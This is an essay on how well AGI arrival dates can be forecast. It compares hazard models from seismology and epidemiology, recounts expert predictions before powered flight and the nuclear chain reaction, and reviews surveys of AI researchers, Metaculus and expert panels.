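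The hazard can also rise without any growth in effort if the invention needs many steps in sequence. In the earlier example of 25 missing insights that take two years each on average, the expected wait is 50 years, the same as for a constant hazard of 2% a year. But the 80% interval is 38 to 63 years, compared with 5 to 114 for the constant hazard, under which a single step could bring success in any year. With 25 steps, success is almost impossible in the first few years and becomes likely only when most of the steps are done.

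Because stress builds up along a fault after each earthquake, seismologists have tried forecasting with a hazard that rises over time. At Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, earthquakes of similar size had come about every 22 years since 1857, the latest in 1966. In 1985, USGS recounts, the seismologists Bakun and Lindh gave a 95% chance that the next would come between 1985 and 1993. It came in 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, call the prediction unsuccessful and say that a simple null hypothesis was enough to expect the 2004 earthquake. A constant hazard of one in 22 a year, for instance, would have given the nine-year window only about a 34% chance. Because no such earthquake came in that window, the logarithmic penalty is 3.0 for the 95% forecast and 0.4 for the constant hazard. The constant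 hazard would have scored better even though Bakun and Lindh based their forecast on a plausible mechanism and a regular record.

Japan's government has had a related problem forecasting earthquakes in the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench where huge earthquakes generally come every 100 to 150 years. The last was in 1946. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), the official committee used to put the chance of another within 30 years at about 80%. In 2025 it replaced this with two estimates: "60-90% or higher" from a model that uses measurements of how far past earthquakes lifted the land, and 20–50% from the model it uses elsewhere. The committee couldn't say which was scientifically better, so it published both. At least nine such earthquakes have struck since 684, while AI forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to work from.

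### Where the analogy breaks down

The biggest difference is that pandemics have happened before, so epidemiologists can use the record both to be sure of another one and to estimate roughly how often to expect one. People who are just as sure of AGI must have some other basis, perhaps the argument that the brain is a physical system and engineers can eventually match it. That argument might be right, but it doesn't give a yearly rate, and it leaves more room for doubt. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI will never come, and otherwise expects a constant 2% chance each year, her median moves from 34 to 40 years and her 80% interval has no upper end.

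*AGI as a black swan event* uses human height as an example. Anyone can say with high confidence that a stranger is between one and two metres tall, because so many other people have been measured. The post concludes that statistics are less useful for breakthroughs, which may depend on one exceptional person or a small group. That seems right, but statistics still have some use, because a forecaster can compare AGI with other inventions or famous mathematical problems and look at how long those took. It is hard to decide which cases to include, though. Even for pandemics, the answer changed by a factor of two depending on what people counted.

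The difference that most helps AI forecasters is effort. AI companies are spending enormous sums to bring AGI closer, whereas hardly anyone is trying to start a pandemic and public health workers are trying to prevent one. If each unit of research has the same chance of finding the answer, and the amount of research doubles every three years, then the hazard also doubles every three years, as in the example above. Forecasters could then predict AGI from company budgets. But the chance per unit might fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, and if it halved every three years, the hazard wouldn't rise at all. Forecasters can't directly measure how much closer each dollar brings AGI, even though they can measure spending fairly well.

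Inventions also tend to have precursors, while pandemics mostly don't. In *Will there be a warning for the next pandemic?*, Lessler and Metcalf (2026) call another pandemic "almost assured" but expect no detectable failed attempts before it. When scientists detected the 2009 influenza virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, both could already spread efficiently between people.

Their model explains why. Suppose a virus needs five mutations to spread well in humans, and the mutations make no difference until all five are present. If a person catches a virus that already has four, it will almost certainly acquire the fifth during that infection. If it has two or fewer, it has almost no chance of acquiring the rest. A virus therefore tends to succeed nearly at once or not at all. Most of the needed mutations accumulate in animals, where there are vastly more copies of the virus and nobody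 is tracking the mutations.

Near misses can therefore be reassuring. Every time a virus infects people and fails to spread, Lessler and Metcalf become less worried about it. Rabies has infected millions of people over the centuries without evolving to pass efficiently between them, and nobody now expects it to. Lessler and Metcalf make an exception when conditions change, such as when farming methods let bird flu circulate among cattle, because past failures to spread are weak evidence about conditions that didn't exist at the time.

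A failed attempt at an invention is harder to interpret. Builders may learn how to fly further from an aircraft that hops a few metres and crashes, whereas the rabies virus learns nothing from an infection. But repeated failures with one approach can also suggest that the approach doesn't work. AI systems that do part of what people can do are precursors of AGI if the abilities they lack are similar to those they have. They are much weaker evidence that AGI is coming if it needs something they lack entirely. The two sides in the 2025 debate about language models disagreed about which of these is true.

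Precursors don't give a date unless someone knows how long they usually precede the event, or how often no event follows. USGS describes an earthquake forecast made in China several decades ago, based on small tremors and strange animal behaviour. Many people slept outdoors and survived. The next large earthquake in China had no precursors and killed thousands. Most swarms of small tremors aren't followed by a larger one. Seismologists can check how often a warning sign was followed by an earthquake. No such count exists for AGI, though one does for earlier machines and discoveries.

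Another comparison between the COVID-19 pandemic and AI concerns forecasting how events unfold. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes overlooking crucial features of both Covid and AI progress that seemed foreseeable afterwards. Someone could predict the date of AGI correctly and still make the same mistake about what happens next.

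## What did experts expect shortly before earlier inventions?

Yudkowsky's claim that experts can't see a breakthrough coming rests mainly on examples from aviation and nuclear energy. Most of the famous quotations are real, although later accounts exaggerated at least one, and some of the speakers weren't estimating a date. Once leading researchers in both fields knew how to proceed, they predicted the timing of their next steps fairly well. They reached that point about a year before the first aeroplane flight and nearly four years before the first nuclear reactor.

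### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In July 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright took the largest glider anyone had flown to the dunes near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. One glide covered 389 feet, further than the gliders of their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer and the leading authority on flight. But the wings gave only about a third of the lift the brothers had calculated, and the glider sometimes swung the wrong way when Wilbur tried to turn. They went home in late August doubting they would continue.

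Wilbur's remark from that time survives in three versions, all later recollections. In an account reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur says he predicted that "men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". In a speech at a Paris banquet on November 5, 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he said he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". Orville later remembered the prediction as a thousand years. Time prints the thousand-year version as Wilbur's own words, and If Anyone Builds It also uses it, although Yudkowsky's 2017 essay has fifty years.

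Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "not within our lifetime" and "fifty years" are nearly the same forecast, and Wilbur himself is the source for both. I would discard the thousand years. Even the fifty may not be exact, because Wilbur was joking at his own expense after receiving a medal. He added that he had "ever since refrained from all prediction", but he had made at least two predictions in letters to Chanute that January. Still, he had seriously considered giving up in 1901, and the brothers flew just under 28 months later.

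Chanute was more hopeful. In September 1901, he introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture to a society of engineers, printed as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. He said that engines had become much lighter in fifteen years and that there was "some hope" people would eventually fly for limited purposes, but he gave no date. He thought the main unsolved problem was stability.

The brothers found their error within four months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how they built a wind tunnel and used it to test 38 model wings. By mid-December they knew that the main fault was in Smeaton's coefficient, a number that engineers had trusted for almost 150 years when calculating lift. They built their 1902 glider from their own figures and made more than a thousand glides with it. Wilbur said in 1908 that only its success had made them think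 a practical powered machine was possible. The Wrights therefore first saw a route to powered flight in late 1902, a little over a year before they achieved it.

Their estimates then became much more accurate. In a letter of October 16 (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1903), Wilbur expected to be ready for a trial around November 1 and was sure of success that season, "barring exasperating little accidents". The brothers first tried to take off on December 14, about six weeks later than he had expected, and succeeded on December 17.

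### The newspaper's million years

On October 7, 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. Two days later the *New York Times* ran an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its forecast, as IFLScience recounts, was based on how long birds had needed to evolve wings. If nature took a thousand years to improve a rudimentary wing, the editorial argued, mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a machine that really flew. On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright wrote in his diary, "We started assembly today", according to *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an encyclopedia article on the editorial. He and his brother Wilbur flew 69 days later.

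The editorial is a poor example of expert error because it was mocking Langley with an analogy, and its writer had no access to the Wrights' results. The newspaper was more sensible on December 10, a week before the Wrights' flight, when it advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships (Futility Closet, *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). His machine had just failed again, so the advice was reasonable for him, even though it looks ridiculous as a view of aviation.

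The astronomer Simon Newcomb is a better example because he was an eminent scientist. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, he argued in a magazine article on October 22, 1903, that people couldn't fly. But he wasn't building aircraft either. Many outsiders who hadn't seen the Wrights fly remained doubtful for years, and some in France accused them of bluffing until Wilbur flew near Le Mans in August 1908, almost five years after the brothers' first powered flight.

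### Moonshine and the chain reaction

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". *The Times* of London printed the remark the next day. Rutherford had been discussing experiments that split atoms with beams of protons. Nearly all the protons missed, so the experimenters put in far more energy than they got out. He was right about that method but wrong to dismiss methods nobody had found yet. The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

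Rutherford may not have entirely believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) that Rutherford privately told a senior British official the work might one day matter for defence.

The newspaper report irritated the physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London. By his own account, he found the answer while waiting to cross a street. Neutrons, discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first nucleus would set off two more, which would set off four, and so on. After about eighty doublings, the reaction would have reached most of the atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

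Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, and his experiments failed to find one. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty on December 21, 1938, to say it no longer needed to keep the patent secret. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted the paper showing that neutrons split uranium. Szilard withdrew his letter a month later.

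I think this example supports Yudkowsky better than Rutherford's remark does. Szilard was the most optimistic expert in the field and had already worked out the principle, yet he lost hope in the same week as the discovery he needed.

The Enrico Fermi estimate that Yudkowsky cites dates from early 1939, after news of fission had reached America. In his recollections, Szilard says he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi about a chain reaction, and that Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent.

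So Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible at all, and he gave no date. Yudkowsky turns this into 90% confidence that it was impossible, which is the same number but sounds much more like a blunder. A single 10% chance that came true doesn't show that Fermi was badly calibrated. (Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the citation.)

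Fermi's 10% estimate was soon out of date. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn at Columbia University detected the neutrons released by fission, as did Fermi's group there and a team in Paris. A few dozen physicists could now name the remaining steps to a reactor, which were to collect enough uranium and find a pure material that would slow the neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi ran the first reactor in Chicago on December 2, 1942, nearly four years after his estimate.

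Experts took longer to see that an atomic bomb was feasible. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about 600 grams of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Their estimate was far too low, since a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, but it persuaded the British government that someone could build a bomb during the war.

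If Anyone Builds It is right that Szilard couldn't have promised an atomic test in six years when he warned the American government in August 1939. But the letter, which Einstein signed, said it was "almost certain" that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium "could be achieved in the immediate future", and that bombs were much less certain. The chain reaction took three years and four months. The forecast was rough, but far more useful than "could be tomorrow, could be decades".

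### Dates set with a route in view

Some forecasts came from people who could already name the steps:

| Event | Forecast made | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial of the Wrights' powered aircraft | October 1903 | About November 1, 1903 | December 14, 1903 |
| Enough uranium for a first atomic bomb | July 1941 | End of 1943 | Mid-1945 |
| First nuclear chain reaction | January 1942 | January 1943 | December 1942 |
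| First atomic bomb | January 1942 | January 1945 | July 1945 |
| Moon landing | February 1961 | 1968–1970 | July 1969 |
| Fusion ignition with lasers | 2009 | 2012 | December 2022 |

The 1941 forecast is from the MAUD Committee, the British government's panel on the bomb. Rhodes gives the two 1942 dates as targets set by Arthur Compton, who directed the American work on plutonium. Compton set them before anyone had made enough plutonium to see, yet the reactor came a month early and the bomb about half a year late.

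The Moon forecast came from a NASA committee led by the engineer George Low. Three months later President Kennedy set the goal of landing "before this decade is out". No American had yet orbited the Earth, and NASA didn't choose its method of landing until 1962, but engineers could estimate a date because they could list what they had to build and roughly how long each part would take. Meeting the date also depended on funding, and NASA received more than 4% of federal spending at the peak. In 2019 the government told NASA to put astronauts back on the Moon by 2024, but NASA had a much smaller share of the budget and missed the date.

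Fusion is the main case of experts expecting success too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Physicists already knew that fusion powers the Sun, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb. They also knew that the main remaining step was to hold an extremely hot gas together for long enough. But they couldn't estimate how much work that step would take, because the gas kept escaping in ways their theories hadn't predicted.

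The National Ignition Facility in California had a similar problem half a century later. Its staff finished building the lasers in 2009 and planned to reach ignition by 2012, meaning that the fuel would release more energy than the lasers put in. They succeeded ten years late. They had predicted from computer models that the design would work, so they believed that the route was visible. Visibility is therefore hard to use as a test, because the people in the best position to judge whether they can see the whole route are sometimes wrong.

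Some fusion forecasts depended on funding. In 1976, US government planners estimated when a demonstration fusion power plant could run under five different budgets. They estimated that it could run in 1990 with the largest budget but never with the smallest. Funding later fell below even the smallest budget, so the failure to build a plant by 1990 doesn't show that the planners were wrong.

Bhabha expected fusion far too soon, and Wilbur Wright expected flight too late. Both errors support the view that experts can't give a good date while they don't know how much work remains. Fusion is a useful counterexample because Yudkowsky's cases alone might suggest that breakthroughs usually come sooner than experts think.

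### Which forecasts people remember

In a letter to Chanute of January 16, 1908, Wilbur also predicted that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. The First World War proved him right. According to Smithsonian Education, he said in 1909 that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris because no known motor could run for four days. Charles Lindbergh made the flight eighteen years later, in under 34 hours. Wilbur knew more about flying in 1909 than almost anyone, but he was judging future aircraft by the speed and engines of that year.

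Wilbur also thought that his rivals were far behind. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), written on January 1, repeats his prediction that anyone working independently would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight. He made fun of three aviation pioneers in France who had wrongly predicted two years earlier that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. One of them, the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, had flown 220 metres near Paris in November 1906, but according to *Navigating the Air*, he was hardly as far along as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903.

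Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. That flight refuted Wilbur only if it counts as an independent solution. French builders had started from descriptions of the Wrights' gliders, and they still lacked the Wrights' control in turns. The French aviator Léon Delagrange said "We are beaten" when he saw Wilbur fly that August.

People quote the fifty-year forecast because the first flight came only two years later. If the flight had come in 1950, the forecast would have been excellent, but few people would quote it. Newspaper editors and compilers of quotations also prefer confident errors to cautious statements. Few people now quote *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine comment that praised Langley's attempt and blamed the newspapers for the ridicule, whereas the *Washington Post*'s 1897 statement that "It is a fact that man can't fly"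 still appears in histories such as the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*.

Even if experts were perfectly calibrated, many inventions would arrive shortly after an expert said they were decades away. Suppose a thousand experts each give a different invention a median of fifty years, and each invention has the constant hazard rate this implies, about 1.4% a year. About 32 of the inventions will arrive within 28 months. A chapter that covered only those 32 forecasts and left out the other 968 would make the experts look badly calibrated.

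The anecdotes are good evidence that a leading expert can be far from certain of success shortly before achieving it, but they can't show how often that happens. Estimating the frequency requires collecting forecasts without selecting the ones that make a good story.

### Studies of many forecasts

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of experts check the list. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in general. In computing and communications, the field closest to AI, the figure was about 80%. The check could not show whether an innovation came earlier than they expected, because one that arrived in 1970 counted as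 a success even if they had expected it in 1999.

Carie Mullins examined a wider range of forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012), a report by the Tauri Group, an American consultancy. Her team took predictions from published documents, worked out what each one claimed, and checked whether and when it had come true. They grouped the forecasts by method, and six of the eight methods had significantly higher success rates than random guessing. The exceptions were the games-and-scenarios method and qualitative trend analysis, which describes trends without fitting numbers to them.

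Shannon Fye, Steven Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, then tested nine characteristics that might affect a technology forecast's accuracy in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and numerical methods did better than qualitative ones. Forecasts drawn from experts had the most predicted events that happened, while numerical methods were better at predicting when. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between easy calls and hard calls, except that a better method improved the hard calls.

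Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is the best evidence against treating Wright or Bhabha as typical. But the finding may understate forecasters' optimism, because nobody can measure the timing error for an event that hasn't happened yet. If the study counts only events that occurred, its average excludes a fusion plant promised for 1975.

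These results count against the strong version of the claim, since forecasts of new technology did contain some information about timing. But many of the forecasts were about improvements to existing things, such as faster computers, and the forecasters may have already known how to make them. A fair test of the claim would separate those forecasts from forecasts of inventions that nobody yet knew how to make, but none of the three studies did this.

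### How often progress jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), written by Katja Grace, the research group AI Impacts studied how often a technology suddenly departs from its past trend. The group assembled 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships, the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented, and they called a jump large if it represented more than a century.

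AI Impacts found ten events that caused large, clear jumps, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump. Large jumps happened at an average rate of about one per trend every thousand years, which would give a trend roughly a 5% chance of one in fifty years. This is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

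Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress, but they made no clear difference to the energy released per dollar because the first bombs were so expensive.

Extending the trend in explosive power from 1940 would have given a date for the atomic bomb that was off by thousands of years. Compton knew the physics and had government funding for the work, and his forecast was off by six months.

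## How have dated predictions of human-level AI turned out?

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from that. Predictions like Simon's gave AI forecasting its poor reputation, but they came from a few confident people. Since 2016, much larger groups have given dates in surveys and on forecasting sites. Most of those dates are still in the future, so the predictions can't have failed yet, but many of the dates have changed by a lot.

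### Dates that have passed

A website called The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects the best-known failures, including these:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" will probably exist | 2000 |
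| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

The chess prediction came true 29 years late, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Most of the others were too early by any reasonable definition, but some look worse in a list than in context. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, said only that the machine he predicted was "more probable than not" by 2000. If he meant 51%, his Brier penalty is 0.26, compared with the maximum of 1 for someone who was certain.

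The 1970 quotation comes from an article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach, who wrote that Minsky expected such a machine in "three to eight years". Minsky said Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach also reported that other AI researchers thought this timetable was wishful and commonly said they needed 15 years. So even if the quotation is accurate, it is poor evidence of what the field believed. The 15-year estimate was also too short.

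Moravec's 2010 date was mainly about hardware. In *Mind Children* he estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the hardware forecast was right, but the expected abilities didn't follow. Moravec could extend a trend in computing speed, but he had no similar trend for what people would manage to do with it.

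The Archive also counts the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge as wrong, because he wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. But in the same essay he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended yet.

A list of incorrect predictions can't show how often people were right, or what less outspoken researchers thought. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a machine would have the intelligence of an adult human. Their median answer was about fifty years, or roughly 2022. That was too early by most definitions of AGI, but much closer than Minsky's or Simon's predictions.

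### Ninety-five predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Yudkowsky's institute had assembled a database of 257 public statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range. When a statement dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, they used that date without adjusting it.

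More than a third of the predictions were that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and like the old predictions that had already failed. This would be good evidence for the strong version of the claim, that dates given before the route is visible carry no information, because experts who knew something about the date ought to make different predictions from everyone else.

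The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column called "expert authority", which described how a person had arrived at the date, and 62 predictions had that label, exactly the number of expert predictions Armstrong and Sotala had reported. Their "non-experts" therefore included experts who had used a model or an argument instead of intuition. Some people, including Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had made several predictions and appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

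AI Impacts then corrected the data and sorted people by occupation. Researchers working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps only because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. People who volunteered a prediction in public also gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. This is a serious problem for any collection of public statements, since someone who thinks AGI is two centuries away has little reason to write about it.

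The original finding is still circulating. In an article about a later survey, Breezyscroll cites research from 2012, probably Armstrong and Sotala's, as showing that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. Their paper couldn't have shown that even without the mistake, because most of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future. They could compare how far ahead the dates were, but they couldn't measure the accuracy of most predictions.

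The clustering fits an old joke, Platt's law, that AI is always about thirty years away. Alexander's 2023 essay on AI forecasts, *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests why people might like that number. Thirty years is short enough to interest an audience but long enough that nobody asks which line of research will succeed, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

Predictions that always put human-level AI the same number of years away don't prove that people are choosing a comfortable number. Anyone who thinks it has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, would also predict the same wait every time. One person would be wrong to keep predicting that wait for many decades, but twenty people who each predicted it once might all have been reasonable.

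### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of the selection problem because the organizers choose whom to ask. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using nearly the same questions each time. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Another is about the full automation of labor.

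| Survey | Researchers | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead | Median date for full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

A fourth survey followed in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI in its title as "sooner than we thought".

There is a wide spread around each median. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts adds that individual researchers disagreed a lot. A newspaper that reports only "2047" makes the forecast sound much more precise than it was.

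The combined dates also depend on how the organisers calculate them. Each researcher gives three points, for instance the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 45% and 45% chance by 2045. The average is 60%, which puts the group's 50% date before 2045, although two of the three think HLMI is more likely to come after 2045. Using the median, 45%, would put the group's date after 2045.

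The choice of method has affected the published figures. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for the full automation of labor was 100 years, while the combined forecast from the same survey was 122 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the 2016 date for HLMI as 2058 instead of 2061. The 2022 date was 2059 in AI Impacts' preliminary results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, instead of 2060. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but even the smallest is one year, which is as large as the whole change in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2022.

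Mostly different people also answer each time, so some of the change between surveys could come from who was answering. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, and in 2023 the organisers went from two conferences to six. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that avoids this problem by including some of the people from 2016. As a group, those researchers gave 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019. The people contacted for the first time in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2016 result.

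AI researchers' forecasts did not get steadily earlier as AI improved. Their overall forecast for HLMI barely moved for six years, and one group followed over time gave a date 14 years later than its previous one. The overall forecast then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

### Forty-five years or 122?

The two dates in the 2016 survey differ by 77 years, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Different random groups received different versions of the questions, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain for the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so the gap could arise without any researcher contradicting himself. But because the groups were random, a gap this large must come mainly from the questions.

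Sarma and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that researchers add time for companies to adopt the machines. But in both questions, AI Impacts told researchers to think about "feasibility, not adoption" (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). This counts against the explanation, though some researchers may have ignored the instruction, especially since the word "labor" brings the economy to mind.

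The order of the questions may also matter. Researchers estimated dates for several specific occupations before they reached the full-automation question. Someone who has just thought about how a machine would replace a surgeon may look for the hardest job to automate, and the date for all jobs can't be earlier than the date for that one. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and may not prompt the same search. If this explanation is right, the later date is arguably better considered, because the researchers who gave it had more obstacles in mind.

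Alexander thinks most of the researchers had no settled opinion and made one up when asked, so small changes in wording had large effects. Many of them worked on narrow problems, such as recognising images, and may never have thought about when machines would do everything. The 2016 answers show other signs of this. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching a certain image-recognition milestone said 2020, while others, asked for the chance that it would happen by 2026, also said 50%.

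The 2022 survey still included some milestones that AI had already reached. One was playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which three judges agreed a program had done in 2019. The researchers' median date for it was 2027. If experts can miss an achievement from three years earlier, their dates for HLMI are probably not based on much close study of the evidence.

An experiment could separate the last two explanations. If the list of occupations causes the gap, asking about HLMI after the same list should produce a later date. If researchers have no settled opinion, their answers should also shift with changes unrelated to difficulty, such as whether they are asked for a year or a probability. The image-recognition answers suggest that unsettled opinion explains at least part of the gap, but the effect there was about six years, not 77.

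The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation persisted in later surveys, at 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved a year earlier while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Both dates clearly moved earlier only in 2023. That shared movement deserves more weight than either date.

### Forecasting sites and expert panels

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their predictions at any time. Between 2021 and 2023, their median date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2033, with most of the change in the first year. Since then it has moved by only about three years, to 2030.

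The forecast for a second Metaculus question, with an easier set of tests, moved more erratically. According to Alexander, the predicted date started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then drifted about 15 years further into the future for no obvious reason, before falling sharply again in April 2022. That month Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model that did better than GPT-3 mainly because Google had trained it with more computing power. One forecaster explained in the comments that Google could now turn money into better AI without theoretical breakthroughs. Another thought the crowd had been far too slow all along. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected the date, though they surprised the public much more.

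Kokotajlo, who was working at OpenAI at the time, gave a less flattering reason for such jumps. He hadn't updated his own forecast on the question for two years. He thought dramatic news often prompts people to rethink the problem, so their forecasts change even when they learn little from the news itself.

Expert panels give later dates than Metaculus. The most recent large panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), answered in April and May 2026. The study defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median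 for superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both opinions would give AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057. It is easy to quote 2050 without the assumption, which makes the panel's forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

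It is also odd that the panel's date is no earlier than the 2023 survey's 2047. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and the panel had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two groups are made up of different people, and waiting for a majority to agree would add some time. Still, it is hard to believe that researchers' forecasts have moved steadily earlier when a comparable panel gives a later date for what looks like an easier target.

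People who seek out AI forecasting give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's survey had a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's group runs that survey, so it probably attracts people who already expect AGI soon. A reader in 2026 could therefore find a median of 2030 or 2050, depending on which group's forecasts she read.

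The forecasters who publish most often can also change their minds abruptly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, an AI would be good enough at research for a company to dismiss its human researchers. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed progress.

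### When do revisions suggest a mistake?

A forecaster should change her mind when she learns something, so all this movement doesn't by itself show that the forecasters don't know what they are doing. But she shouldn't be able to predict how her forecast will change. If she gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance today and expects to say 40% next year, she already has a reason to say 40%.

Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 25% chance of news that will raise her probability to 60%, and it will otherwise drop to 20%, then her probability today should be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, which is 30%.

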